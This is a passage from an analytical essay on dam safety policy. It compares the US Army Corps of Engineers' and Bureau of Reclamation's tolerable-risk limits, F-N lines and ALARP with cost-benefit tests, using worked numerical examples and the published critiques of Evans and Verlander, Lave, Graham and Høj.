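The net-benefit test sets k at 1. Under the Australian ratings, the case for a measure is poor only if justifying it would require a k of 10 or more near the limit, or 3 or more near the bottom of the range. On this reading, the extra weight reflects a judgment that people should get more protection from a risk someone else imposes on them than they would be willing to pay for themselves. An economist could object that the extra weight leads to more deaths, because an owner who spends $142 million to prevent one expected death could have prevented ten elsewhere with the same money, if other measures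 are available at $14.2 million per death prevented.

The other reading is that ALARP is a duty owed to the people at risk, and the ratio is only one piece of evidence about whether the owner has met it. Asquith's test supports this reading because it puts the burden of proof on the owner. A cost-benefit analyst works from the best estimate, which gives the warning system a ratio of 10.6 and makes a poor case for buying it. But the same evidence is compatible with a ratio of 3.5, so an owner who must prove gross disproportion would have to buy the system or produce a better estimate.

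Relying on good practice also makes more sense if the requirement is a duty than if it is a calculation. An owner who left out a standard filter would have to justify the omission, even if nobody could estimate how many deaths the filter would prevent. Reclamation's defensive features are a clearer example. If a feature has no measurable effect on the risk, the expected deaths prevented are effectively zero and the cost to save a statistical life has no meaningful value, so only engineering judgment can support adding it.

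In British law, the case for a separate duty is strong because an owner has to persuade a court. FERC partly keeps this arrangement by requiring the owner to make its case to an outside regulator. The Corps' version is closer to a cost-benefit test: it draws the line at a ratio of 1 but allows for other considerations. The Corps and Reclamation each decide whether a further measure is practicable at their own dams, and no outsider can hold them to the burden of proof that Asquith placed on the mine owner.

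## When do the limits and a cost-benefit test give opposite answers?

The US Army Corps of Engineers requires a dam to meet the tolerable-risk limit regardless of cost. This rule and the net-benefit test both favor a cheap repair to a dam that is likely to fail and stands above a large town. They disagree when a repair costs far more than the harm it is expected to prevent, and when a failure would destroy a lot of property but kill few people.

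### A repair that only the limit requires

The example dam with three failure modes has an annual failure probability of 0.000083. Its annualized life loss is 0.002, which is twice the limit. Suppose a failure would do $1 billion of damage. Suppose also that the only available repair costs $60 million and cuts the probability of every failure mode tenfold.

The repair would prevent 0.0018 expected deaths a year, worth about $25,600 at the current $14.2 million per statistical life. It would also avert 90 percent of the expected damage, or about $74,700 a year. An analyst converts these yearly benefits to a present value to compare them with the one-time cost of the repair. For a benefit that never ends, the present value is the yearly amount divided by the interest rate. At 3 percent, the prevented deaths are worth about $0.85 million and the averted damage about $2.5 million. The total of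 $3.3 million is about $57 million less than the repair would cost, so the repair fails the net-benefit test.

The limit still requires the Corps to act. Cutting the life loss slightly more than in half would be enough, but if the $60 million repair is the only way to do that, the Corps has to make it. The repair would cost about $960 million per statistical life saved, more than 67 times the value of a statistical life.

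A different interest rate would not change the result. The benefits are worth $1.4 million at 7 percent and $5 million at 2 percent, both far below the cost. The repair would pass the cost-benefit test at 3 percent only if a failure caused about $24 billion in damage, or if the dam were 18 times as likely to fail, a chance of about 1 in 670 a year.

### A repair that only the net-benefit test supports

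A second hypothetical dam has a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing each year. A failure would kill two people and cause $20 billion in damage. The dam is well within every limit, but a $10 million repair would cut its failure probability tenfold.

| | Example dam | Second dam |
|---|---|---|
| Annual failure probability | 0.000083 | 0.00005 |
| Annualized life loss | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Damage from a failure | $1 billion | $20 billion |
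| Cost of the repair | $60 million | $10 million |
| Value of prevented deaths, at 3 percent | $0.85 million | $0.04 million |
| Value of averted damage, at 3 percent | $2.5 million | $30 million |
| Net benefit at 3 percent | −$57 million | +$20 million |
| Net benefit at 7 percent | −$59 million | +$3 million |
| Do the limits require action? | Yes | No |

Such a dam could exist if residents had hours to leave but a region depended on its reservoir for water and power. The US Army Corps of Engineers also counts evacuation costs and harm to property around the emptied reservoir as damage. It leaves out the cost of rebuilding a destroyed dam, because rebuilding is a separate decision that depends on the new dam's benefits.

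The limits alone would not require the $10 million repair, but the Corps would probably make it anyway under ALARP, because the averted damage exceeds the cost.

The present value of a repair is easy to write down:

Present value = reduction in yearly failure probability × (deaths × value of a statistical life + damage) ÷ interest rate

A dam exactly at the Corps' limits might have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a failure that would kill ten people and do $1 billion of damage. A repair that eliminated this risk would be worth only $3.8 million at a 3 percent discount rate. If the dam's risk were slightly higher, the limits would require a repair at any price, but a repair costing much more than $3.8 million would fail the net-benefit test.

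### Economists and the probable maximum flood

Before the US agencies adopted numerical limits, economists were already using comparisons like these to question the older standard that a high-hazard dam must survive the probable maximum flood. A national inspection program begun in 1977 found many dams that could not. Lave, Resendiz‐Carrillo and McMichael (1990), in *Safety goals for high‐hazard dams*, cite an estimate of at least $10 billion to fix them. They point out that the standard is stricter than the criteria for other causes of dam failure and the wind and earthquake criteria for other structures. Hydrologists also revise the probable maximum flood upward from time to time, so a dam that once met the standard may need another retrofit.

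Lave and colleagues propose treating property and lives separately. Owners would decide how far to protect property by comparing expected costs and benefits, with an adjustment for extremely large losses. They would protect lives mainly through warning and evacuation. If a proposed dam could cause a very large disaster, planners would first ask whether to build it at all.

The best-known example is Mohawk Dam, a Corps flood-control dam in Ohio that Resendiz-Carrillo and Lave studied in 1990. The figures here come from Lave and Apt's *Planning for Natural Disasters in a Stochastic World*. The Corps had built the dam to pass the probable maximum flood, but a later revision put that flood at 10,800 cubic meters per second, more than five times the largest flood in 66 years of records. The Corps estimated that such a flood would do $900,000 of damage if the dam failed and $550,000 if it held.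 Enlarging the spillway would therefore save at most $350,000, but it would cost $2 million.

The retrofit's $2 million cost is equivalent to $60,000 a year at 3 percent, so the dam would have had to fail about once every six years for the retrofit to pay for itself. The Corps still enlarged the spillway, even though the probable maximum flood would occur only once in 2.2 million years or once in 4.6 quadrillion years, depending on the statistical distribution used.

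These figures cover only flood damage. Lave and Apt leave out the value of the dam itself, the lost flood protection, and any deaths, although few people lived downstream. The calculation also covers only one failure mode. According to Wikipedia's *Mohawk Dam*, the Corps later put the dam on its "Urgent" safety list and began planning to stabilize it.

A tolerable risk limit would probably not have required the larger spillway either. If the estimated chance of a flood destroying the dam was even roughly right, it was far below 1 in 10,000 a year. Mohawk is therefore strong evidence against a standard that ignores probability, but it doesn't show that a risk limit wastes money.

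Wayne Graham of the Bureau of Reclamation made the same criticism on a national scale in 2000. Water Power Magazine's *Placing risks in perspective* reports Graham's estimate that bringing every US dam up to the standard would cost about $75 billion. The benefits of these modifications are often less than 1 percent of their cost, and some modifications cost more than $1 billion per life saved. Graham proposed rejecting any modification that costs more than $5 million per life saved.

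Graham also estimated that about 105 construction workers would die doing $75 billion of work, while overtopping failures had killed fewer than three people a year. This compares a one-time total with a yearly rate. If the work prevented three deaths a year, the deaths prevented would exceed the construction deaths after 35 years.

The yearly rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 25 years of records. Water Power Magazine reports an average of five deaths a year from all dam failures in that period, but notes that one earlier failure killed 2,209 people. Spread over the 126 years from 1874 to 2000, that disaster alone would add more than 17 deaths a year. Many early dams were much worse than modern ones, so the old rate is probably too high for today. Even so, 25 years without such a disaster is weak evidence about disasters that happen once in a century.

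### Protecting the dam or the people

Lave and Balvanyos (1998), in *Risk Analysis and Management of Dam Safety*, object that protecting a dam does not always protect the people below it, who may drown even if the dam holds. They consider retrofitting a dam that met the standard when it was built "almost never a good use of funds" and would rather spend the money on warnings and on reducing damage from small and medium floods. Graham adds that a larger spillway can worsen flooding downstream.

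Lave and Apt describe a dam that can hold a flood expected once in 50 years but would fail in one expected once in 100 years. The owner could enlarge the reservoir to stop more floods, or enlarge the spillway so the dam would survive a flood expected once in 1,000 years. They say that US policy was to enlarge the spillway without comparing the benefits of the two options. Their objection also applies to the Corps' limits, because those limits count only incremental risk.

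Lave and Apt would enlarge a spillway until one more unit of capacity costs as much as the loss it prevents:

Extra cost = (loss if the dam fails − loss if it holds) ÷ (1 + interest rate)^(return period in years)

The return period is the average time between floods of a given size. The formula treats the flood as if it will arrive one return period from now, but it could come next year. At a 3 percent discount rate, the formula values preventing a $1 million loss in a once-in-100-years flood at about $52,000. Removing a 1 percent chance of that loss every year is worth about $333,000. For a once-in-10,000-years flood, the formula gives practically nothing, while removing the yearly chance is worth about $3,300. This weakens their general conclusion that protection against the largest floods never pays, but not the Mohawk result, which doesn't depend on the formula.

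### If nobody knows the odds

Many engineers distrusted the probabilities in these calculations. In *Water Resources*, a US Army Corps of Engineers oral history, an engineer recalls trying to persuade people that a dam needed work because its probable maximum flood had grown. They would answer that such a flood was very unlikely to hit that dam. The engineer replied that working out how unlikely was something "you don't know how to do".

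Flood records from the Rio Grande in New Mexico support that reply. Lave and Apt report that four common statistical distributions fitted 86 years of records there equally well but gave return periods for the probable maximum flood ranging from 350 years to 11 million years. If a flood of that size would destroy a dam, the dam's failure probability would be nearly 30 times the Corps' limit under the shortest estimate and less than a thousandth of the limit under the longest.

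The same uncertainty could reverse the result of a net-benefit test. With $1 billion at stake and a 3 percent discount rate, preventing the failure would be worth about $95 million under the shortest estimate and about $3,000 under the longest. The engineer's objection therefore supports keeping a design standard as a check, as the Corps does, but not preferring a risk limit to a net-benefit test.

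Graham also suspected a less technical motive, that dam professionals don't want to be associated with a failure that kills people and may be personally liable for one. The old standard spared them some difficult decisions. A numerical limit could do the same if engineers relied on it alone, which the Corps tells them not to do.

### The case for a limit

The Corps and FERC defend the limit on equity grounds, partly on the premise that people below a dam bear a risk for the benefit of others. That premise fits a family living below a reservoir that irrigates farms elsewhere. It fits a flood-control dam less well, because the people the dam endangers are often the ones it protects. With Mohawk Dam in place, for example, residents downstream could expect an uncontrolled flood less than once in 500 years.

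The argument also needs the principle that nobody should have to bear more than a set risk, however much others gain. But this principle supports only a limit on individual risk, and everyone below the example dam already faces a risk of less than 1 in 10,000 a year. The dam exceeds only the limit on annualized life loss. If slightly more than half of the people in danger moved away, the dam would meet every limit, but nobody who stayed would be any safer. Fairness to each resident therefore can't justify the $60 million repair, so the Corps has to rely on society's aversion to disasters that kill many people at once.

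The owner's responsibility is another reason for a limit. Someone who stores a lake above a town has created a danger, and arguably owes the town more than a stranger who could pay to make it safer. The US Army Corps of Engineers has a related rule that it must never operate a dam so that the flood hazard downstream is greater than it would be without the dam. The limits go further, because incremental risk compares a breach with an intact dam, not with an undammed river. A dam may therefore make a town safer overall by stopping ordinary floods and still exceed the limit. Defending the limit on these grounds means holding that an owner can't offset the danger of failure against the good the dam does.

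Responsibility alone doesn't determine how much the owner should spend. If strict liability made the example dam's owner pay $14.2 million for each death and full compensation for damage, the $60 million repair would save the owner only $3.3 million in expected payments. An owner who cared only about money would skip the repair, which also fails the net-benefit test. A supporter of the limit can answer that compensation is not enough, because the people who died can't receive it.

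Some people also doubt that money can measure a disaster. The Corps lists harms with no obvious price, such as relatives' grief, the effect of many deaths on a community, and the loss of a familiar landscape, and it calls them real and allows them to support a decision. In the example, the average failure would kill 24 people and do $1 billion of damage, a total loss of about $1.3 billion. The total would have to be about $24 billion to justify the repair, so the uncounted harms would have to be about 17 times as large as the counted ones. The uncounted harms seem unlikely to be that large, though they could decide a closer case.

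In *Risk Analysis for Dam Safety Evaluation*, a report for the Corps, Stedinger, Heath and Thompson (1996) object more broadly that expected values play down catastrophic losses, because multiplying by a tiny probability makes even a huge loss look small. A review for the Corps' Institute for Water Resources similarly finds that conventional economic rules are hard to extend to events this rare and destructive. However, one of the Corps' own limits is on annualized life loss, which is also an expected value, so the objection to expected values applies to that limit too.

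Stedinger and colleagues criticize the probable maximum flood standard for allowing no trade-off between cost and risk, and they want risk analysis to complement the standard. They want decision-makers to see the whole range of possible losses and the probability of each. One method they discuss divides the range into parts and reports the expected damage in each, so that a single average doesn't hide a rare catastrophe.

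### The case for net benefits

The main argument for the net-benefit test is that the money could prevent more deaths elsewhere. If other safety programs can prevent a death for $14.2 million, $60 million would prevent about four. The repair to the example dam would prevent that many only after more than 2,000 years. On this view the limit is also unfair, because it protects people who happen to live below a dam at the expense of people who would have gained more from the same spending.

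The argument assumes that preventing a death elsewhere counts the same as preventing one among the people below the dam. Someone who believes the owner has a special duty to those people will reject that assumption. A factory owner could not excuse a dangerous boiler by giving the repair money to a hospital, even if the hospital saved more lives. Still, the duty would have to be very strong to outweigh a difference this large.

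Another premise is that someone would spend the money on the better program. Graham compares the five people a year killed by dam failures with more than 5,000 pedestrians killed by vehicles. But a dam agency that turns down a repair cannot give the money to a highway department, and Congress might not move it there either. The premise is much more likely to hold within a dam agency's own budget, where money not spent on one dam can repair another.

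### Where cost still matters

The $60 million example assumes that only one repair is available, but the US Army Corps of Engineers may find a cheaper option that shrinks or removes the conflict. Suppose a warning system cut deaths from internal erosion and overtopping by 90 percent but did nothing about earthquakes. Annualized life loss would fall from 0.002 to 0.00092, just below the limit. Preventing those deaths would be worth about $510,000 at a 3 percent discount rate, so if the system cost less than that to buy and run, it would satisfy both rules.

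The limit doesn't specify how to reduce the risk, so an owner might also meet it by storing less water. If lowering the reservoir would make the example dam safe enough and the lost water and power were worth $20 million, lowering it would be a better choice than the $60 million repair.

For each option, the Corps also calculates the net economic benefits and a benefit-cost ratio, which compare the cost with economic losses and leave out deaths. The ratio for the $60 million repair is about 0.04. The Corps must still reach the limit when the ratio is poor, but a poor ratio can delay the work.

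The delay comes from the Corps' separate funding queues for an initial study of the problem, a study of possible repairs, and the design and construction of an approved repair. In the last queue, the Corps considers each dam's urgency and risk, how much the repair would reduce the risk, the cost per statistical life saved, and the benefit-cost ratio. It compares cost-effectiveness among dams in the same urgency class. It may also fund a lower-risk dam first if that would reduce the total risk from all its dams faster.

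Suppose the Corps has $60 million to spend. It could repair the example dam and prevent 0.0018 expected deaths a year, or six other dams above the limit for $10 million each. If each of those six repairs prevented 0.001 expected deaths a year, together they would prevent 0.006, more than three times as many. Funding the six dams first follows the economists' reasoning without formally exempting the example dam from the limit.

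During the wait, the people below the example dam would live with a risk above the limit. At its more urgent dams, the Corps requires temporary measures, such as a lower reservoir or better evacuation plans, to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. If the permanent repair never reached the front of the queue, the result would be much the same as rejecting it because of its cost.

Cost can also affect the decision through the exception for extraordinary circumstances, although the Corps bases that exception on a dam's special benefits, not on the price of a repair. Large benefits are a reason to keep a dam but not to leave it unrepaired, so the exception makes sense only when further repair is impossible or so expensive that the alternative is to give up the dam. Officials would then have to consider the cost of the repair.

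## Are these limits a consistent way to judge rare disasters?

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that F-N lines do not treat similar dangers alike and can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. They would rather minimize the average harm from accidents. Their criticism covers hazardous systems in general, but it applies directly to the Corps and FERC, which both compare dams with an F-N line.

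### A verdict from a single point

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the F-N test as a ratio:

v = the largest value, over all N, of F(N) ÷ C(N)

F(N) is the dam's yearly chance of killing N or more people, C(N) is the chance the line allows, and v is the largest ratio of F(N) to C(N) at any N. A dam with v below 1 passes, and a dam with v of 2 has twice the permitted chance at its worst point. An agency that used v to choose between two designs would pick the one with the smaller maximum ratio, which decision theorists call a minimax rule.

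Evans and Verlander object first that this rule ignores every point except the worst. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing 100 people and cannot fail in any other way. It lies exactly on the Corps' line, so v is 1, and it causes 0.001 expected deaths a year. Another dam has the same failure mode, plus a 9 in 100,000 yearly chance of a failure that kills 10. Its v is also 1, although it causes 0.0019 expected deaths a year, almost twice as many.

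The second objection, which they consider more serious, concerns counting two systems as one. If both systems are tolerable, both intolerable, or both exactly at the limit when judged separately, the pair should be judged the same way. The pair's limit is the sum of the two separate limits because it covers both systems.

Evans and Verlander's counterexample uses accident rates far higher than any dam's, but dividing them by 1,000 puts the example on the Corps' line. In the scaled version, dam A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 people, and dam B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 100. The limits are in brackets.

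| | Chance of 10 or more deaths | Chance of 100 or more deaths | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam A | 0.0001 (0.0001) | 0 (0.00001) | 1 |
| Dam B | 0.00001 (0.0001) | 0.00001 (0.00001) | 1 |
| Both together | 0.00011 (0.0002) | 0.00001 (0.00002) | 0.55 |

Each dam is exactly at its limit, but the pair is at only 55 percent of their combined limit. Dam A uses its whole allowance at 10 deaths, where dam B is well below its own, and the reverse is true at 100 deaths. Adding the allowances lets each dam's unused allowance offset the other's risk.

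The contradiction is sharper if both dams are 50 percent more likely to fail. Each dam then has a v of 1.5 and is unacceptable, yet the pair has a v of about 0.83 and is acceptable. A limit on expected deaths cannot produce this result. Each dam would cause 0.0015 expected deaths a year against a limit of 0.001, and the pair would cause 0.003 against a limit of 0.002, so the dams would exceed the limit whether judged separately or together.

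The opposite contradiction, in which two dams pass separately and fail together, can't happen if the limits are added, but it can if the pair has to meet the limit for a single dam. Dams A and B would then have a combined v of 1.1, so they would fail together even if each were slightly below the line. A fixed cap on expected deaths has the same weakness. Two dams with 0.0009 expected deaths a year each would pass a limit of 0.001 separately and fail it together. The problem comes from holding two dams to one dam's limit, so replacing the F-N line would not solve it.

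### How much risk fits under the line

A dam's expected deaths per year are the sum of F(N) over every N from 1 upward. If the dam has one failure mode and lies exactly on the Corps' line, the answer is always 0.001, whether the failure would kill one person or 1,000. If instead the dam's curve follows the line all the way from one death to 1,000, the sum is

0.001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 0.001 × 7.49 ≈ 0.0075

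Both dams are exactly at the limit, but the second causes about 7.5 times as many expected deaths. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* gets the same factor from a limit line set ten times higher, and concludes that such lines cannot be recommended for evaluating risk.

The factor depends on how far the curve extends. The sum in the brackets is about 0.58 more than the natural logarithm of the largest death toll, so every tenfold increase in that toll adds about 0.0023 expected deaths a year. A curve that followed the line to 10,000 deaths would total 0.0098 expected deaths a year, and the total would keep growing without limit if the curve extended further.

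A dam with such a curve could not pass the Corps' other tests, because the line starts at a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing at least one person, and the limit on annual failure probability is 1 in 10,000. Capping the curve at that limit makes the first ten terms 0.0001 each, or 0.001 in total. The terms from 11 to 1,000 add another 0.0046, so the sum is about 0.0056, still more than five times the life-loss limit.

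A gap this large can arise only if a dam has many different possible death tolls, each as likely as the line allows. If a dam's failures could produce only three different tolls, its expected deaths could be at most 0.003, because each toll can contribute at most 0.001 without crossing the line.

The manual that the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation share has a more realistic example, a dam whose failures would kill between 15 and 225 people. The dam's F-N curve is furthest above the line at 34 deaths, where the annual chance of at least that many deaths is 12.7 times the limit. Its annualized life loss is 0.0202 deaths a year, or 20 times the limit, so the F-N line understates the excess by a factor of only 1.6. For the earlier example dam with three failure modes, the factor is about 2.2, and that was enough for the two limits to give opposite results.

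### What the separate life-loss limit repairs

The limit on annualized life loss closes this gap. A dam with 0.0056 expected deaths a year exceeds the limit even if its curve stays under the F-N line. Expected deaths also add up across failure modes and across dams, so the limit meets Evans and Verlander's consistency condition as long as the limit for two dams together is twice the limit for one.

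Evans and Verlander's objection to the F-N line has little effect on the Corps' or FERC's full set of tests, because any dam that exceeds the Corps' line also exceeds the life-loss limit. The objection matters more where an F-N line is the only societal limit. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a dam engineering journal, F-N charts are the most widely used criteria among jurisdictions that explicitly consider risk in dam safety decisions. The article gives two examples in which choosing between an F-N chart and Reclamation's f-N chart affects the evaluation.

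The Corps' tests still don't rank dams by expected harm, because the limit on failure probability is the same however many people a failure would kill. A dam with a 1 in 9,000 chance of killing one person breaks that limit. A dam with a 1 in 11,000 chance of killing ten people meets every limit, although it causes about eight times as many expected deaths. The agencies accept this because they think even a lone resident should get a basic level of protection. On that view the tests serve two separate aims, but someone who cares only about total harm would think the agency was fixing the wrong dam first.

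Evans and Verlander's own rule, minimizing average harm, could not simply replace the limits either. An agency can use it to judge which of two options is safer, but not whether a dam is safe enough. An agency that followed the rule literally would keep reducing the risk for as long as it could. To know when to stop, it would need either a cap on expected harm, like the life-loss limit, or a comparison with costs, which would lead back to a net-benefit test.

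### One allowance for each reservoir

A limit on each dam's risk does not limit the total risk across all dams. As an illustration, if each of the Bureau of Reclamation's 360 storage dams and dikes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, the agency would average one failure in about 28 years. The chance of at least one failure in any ten years would be about 30 percent. This is not an estimate of the actual risk. Reclamation reports that many of its facilities have estimated failure probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and some of the 360 structures share a reservoir. If each structure had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year, the agency would average one failure in about 278 years.

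Whether the total matters depends on why the limit exists. A limit meant to protect a person living below one dam can ignore the agency's other dams, because her risk is the same whether the agency owns ten or 400. But if the limit reflects society's aversion to disasters, people troubled by a flood that kills 100 are presumably troubled by how often such floods happen anywhere in the country, and that depends on the number of dams. An F-N curve can describe one dam or all the dams in a country. *F-N Curves for Public Safety Risks Associated with Dam Failures* (McCann and Lundqvist, 2022) discusses curves for US dam failures, but the agencies' limits apply to one dam or reservoir at a time.

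The number of dams also affects how much risk the limits allow for the same number of people. Suppose 1,000 people live below one dam, and a failure would kill them all. The life-loss limit allows a 1 in a million chance of that failure each year, or 0.001 expected deaths a year. Suppose instead that the same 1,000 people live in groups of ten below 100 different dams. Each dam can have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing its ten people, so the limits allow 0.1 expected deaths a year, a hundred times as many. An agency that especially wants to avoid large disasters might welcome this, but the factor of 100 comes from the number of dams, not from any estimate of how much worse a large disaster is.

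Whether a reservoir meets the guideline also depends on what counts as one facility, which the Bureau of Reclamation defines according to the project's authorization. If two neighboring reservoirs are separate facilities and each causes 0.0008 expected deaths a year, both are below the guideline. If the authorization treated them as one facility, their total of 0.0016 would be above it, even though the danger to people downstream would be the same.

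Reclamation has a partial remedy, which it calls *risk neutrality*. It prefers changes that don't appreciably increase risk, both at each facility and in total across all its dams, and it applies this preference to new dams and dams taken over from other owners. The policy is flexible enough that Reclamation may, for example, take over a risky dam if the current owner can't maintain it and the public would otherwise be in more danger. That exception makes sense, because the public's risk would fall even though the agency's own total would rise. But risk neutrality applies only to changes in the total, and Reclamation has set no numerical limit on the total itself.

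### Does the slope express aversion to large disasters?

The Bureau of Reclamation attributes the downward slope to society's aversion to large disasters, which it illustrates by comparing road deaths with a plane crash. More than 100 people may die in separate car accidents on an ordinary day in the United States, and most of the public hears nothing about them. An airliner crash that killed more than 100 would be national and international news.

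The example is good evidence that people pay more attention to large accidents, but weaker evidence that each death in one should count for more. The Corps' and Reclamation's line doesn't give those deaths extra weight, because its slope of -1, which Høj calls "risk neutral", keeps expected deaths constant.

A steeper line would express aversion, and Høj calculates how much. A slope of -2 is equivalent to treating the harm of an accident as proportional to the square of the number of deaths, and a slope of -3 to the cube. The table shows the resulting value of each death, in millions of Swiss francs, if the death in a single-fatality accident is valued at 7 million.

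| Deaths in the accident | Slope -1 | Slope -2 | Slope -3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 70 | 700 |
| 100 | 7 | 700 | 70,000 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 7,000 | 7,000,000 |

With a slope of -2, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as almost 7 trillion francs worse than 1,000 separate deaths. Høj compares this with the world's yearly output, which he estimates at less than 100 trillion. He recommends estimating the indirect harm of a large accident directly instead of using a steep line to represent it.

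Large disasters can cause real indirect harms, which an agency could estimate. The Bureau of Reclamation quotes a warning from New South Wales's dam safety committee that a disaster with more than 1,000 deaths could be so costly that Australia's federal government might have to intervene. An agency could also choose a milder slope. With a slope of -1.2, each death in a disaster that killed 1,000 people would count about four times as much as a single death, and the limit for such a disaster would be about 1 in 4 million instead of 1 in a million.

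Aversion can also lower a limit instead of making it steeper. Hartford reports that when the British group behind the nuclear limits compared nuclear risk with other risks, it considered special features of nuclear risk that amounted to an "aversion factor". A lower line would make every nuclear accident less tolerable than an equally deadly accident of another kind, but would not by itself make the limit stricter for large accidents than for small ones.

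Evans and Verlander's preferred rule also allows for aversion to large accidents. They want to minimize expected *disutility*, the average of whatever measure of harm an agency adopts, and that measure can give large accidents extra weight. Some philosophers question whether averaging is the right approach at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of rational choice, but lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it. A supporter of F-N lines could therefore reject the standard by which Evans and Verlander judge them, but would still have to explain why two dams that are unacceptable separately should become acceptable when an analyst adds them together.

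In 2022 the Bureau of Reclamation suggested that the sloping part of its guideline may be easier to explain in terms of individual risk. In this explanation, everyone gets the basic protection of 1 in 10,000, and the slope strengthens it where more people could die. This describes the line's effect correctly but doesn't justify it. If a failure could kill 100 people, the guideline is 1 in 100,000, so someone in a populated valley gets ten times the protection of someone in a hamlet. Concern for individuals would be a reason to protect both equally. Any reason for the extra protection has to depend on the number of people, and the simplest is that preventing 100 deaths is worth more than preventing one, which doesn't require any special aversion to disasters.

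### Looser limits for the largest disasters

The limit in Reclamation's guideline never drops below 1 in a million a year, so the expected deaths it allows increase as the death toll rises above 1,000.

| Deaths from a failure | Sloping line, if it continued | Reclamation's guideline | Expected deaths a year at the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
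| 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 0.1 |

The Bureau of Reclamation argues that beyond a point of diminishing returns, spending more to study or reduce a dam's risk is "economically unfeasible". It adds that dams more likely to fail compete for the same money and usually have simpler repairs. It also says that 1 in a million is 9,000 times lower than the average American's yearly chance of dying.

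That comparison is about one person's risk, so it would be the same for a dam that endangered ten people as for one that endangered 10,000. The argument about competing for money is stronger, but it depends on the cost of repairs. One dam might have a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of killing four people, and another a 1 in 1.25 million chance of killing 10,000. The second causes ten times as many expected deaths, 0.008 a year against 0.0008, yet only the first is above the guideline. Fixing the first dam may well save more lives per dollar. But if that is the reason to fix it first, an agency could compare the lives saved per dollar directly and wouldn't need a rule that treats every dam with an annual failure probability below 1 in a million as under the guideline.

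The floor also brings back the kind of inconsistency that a limit on expected deaths avoids. Suppose a dam could fail only in an extreme earthquake, with a 9 in 10 million chance a year of killing 10,000 people. The dam causes 0.009 expected deaths a year but is below the guideline. Engineers then discover a slow leak with a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of breaching the dam and killing one person. On its own, the leak would be at a tenth of the guideline. Together, the two failure modes have a probability of 0.0000109 a year and cause 0.00901 expected deaths a year, an average of about 830 per failure. That lower average puts the dam on the sloping part of the chart, where the guideline is 0.001 expected deaths a year, so the dam's total risk is now nine times the guideline.

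The leak raised expected deaths by only about 0.1 percent. Fixing it would bring the dam back below the guideline but leave almost all the danger in place. Reclamation's engineers could recognize this when they wrote the dam safety case, but they would be correcting a misleading result from the chart.

The US Army Corps of Engineers' life-loss limit has no probability floor, so a dam that could kill 10,000 people needs a failure probability below 1 in 10 million. This is consistent with the rest of the limit, but nobody can reliably show that a dam meets it. The Corps acknowledges the difficulty in its 2019 levee guidance, which calls for close scrutiny when a breach could kill 1,000 people or more and has a chance of 1 in a million or less, because methods for estimating such low probabilities are limited. Reclamation's guideline sets a probability that engineers have a better chance of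 estimating, but it allows more expected deaths. The Corps keeps the stricter number and leaves officials to decide what to do when the evidence can't show that a dam meets it.

### If the lines only inform judgment

The agencies can reply that they don't base decisions on these numbers alone. The US Army Corps of Engineers says its guidelines "should not be used alone" to decide how safe is safe enough. The Bureau of Reclamation says its guidelines are "merely lines on a drawing" outside their proper context. Hartford reports that Rimington, the main architect of the British framework, says its developers always understood risk figures as approximations with large margins of error, and never as a substitute for examining the engineering.

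This is a good answer to the smaller inconsistencies. The shared manual's example dam has a gap of 1.6 between its two societal tests, which is less than the error Reclamation considers normal in a probability estimate and too small to decide whether to rebuild a dam. The answer is less convincing for the floor, which allows ten times as many expected deaths at 10,000 deaths as at 1,000. That difference comes from the rule, so better estimates would not remove it, and a reviewer who trusts the chart could easily miss it.

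The reply also assumes that people keep treating the lines as rough guides. The Bureau of Reclamation found that its staff had stopped doing so by the time it revised the guidelines in 2011. The original developers had warned against rigid criteria, but after others took over, the agency gradually began recommending action when the mean estimate was above the line and none when it was below.

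## How have the two agencies used the guidelines in practice?

Bureau of Reclamation staff used the guideline as a pass mark, but they also ranked dams in a spreadsheet by estimated risk and put those with the highest estimates first. The bureau concluded in 2011 that this ranking "might have been reasonable" if the same people had produced all the estimates consistently, but they had not.

Reclamation regards threefold errors in risk estimates as normal, and errors of that size can lead the agency to fix the wrong dam first. Suppose the spreadsheet lists one dam at 0.003 expected deaths a year and another at 0.001. If the first estimate is three times too high and the second three times too low, the true figures are 0.001 and 0.003.

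The old guidelines encouraged this use of the numbers by setting a level of annualized life loss above which staff could justify "expedited" action. A single estimate could therefore determine whether to act and how fast.

### What Reclamation changed in 2011

Reclamation dropped the expedited category and required a written argument, called the dam safety case, in every decision document. The team had to explain whether the risk justified action, how urgent the action was, and whether more information would likely change the answer.

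It also introduced five priority ratings, which depend partly on the estimate and partly on judgment. A dam with a very high estimate can receive a less urgent rating than a dam with a lower one if the team has less confidence in the number. Among dams with the same rating, the Bureau of Reclamation generally favored those with one or more of these features:

- Both the failure probability and the annualized life loss exceed the guidelines.
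- A single failure mode accounts for the high risk.
- The danger arises in normal operation, not mainly in large floods or earthquakes.
- The range of estimates is narrow, and the mean and median are close together.
- Engineers can confirm or reduce the risk easily and cheaply.

One good reason to put dangers in normal operation first is that a leak can get worse while engineers wait, whereas waiting does not make an earthquake more likely. The rarity of floods and earthquakes is not another reason, because an annual failure probability already accounts for it. The last item on the list makes cost a factor in the order of work, though not in the guideline itself.

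These changes made it harder to misuse a rough number, but they also made the agency's priorities harder to check. It is much harder to tell whether a team was right to call a risk "very high" instead of "relatively high" than to see whether a spreadsheet is sorted correctly, and the ratings do not define either phrase numerically. Reclamation revised the ratings in 2022 partly to make teams document and justify them more consistently.

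### Five levels of urgency

The Corps also sorts its dams into five classes. The table summarizes the Bureau of Reclamation's 2022 ratings and the Corps' classes, which come from *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role* (2023), a Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress.

| Level | Corps urgency class | Reclamation priority rating |
|---|---|---|
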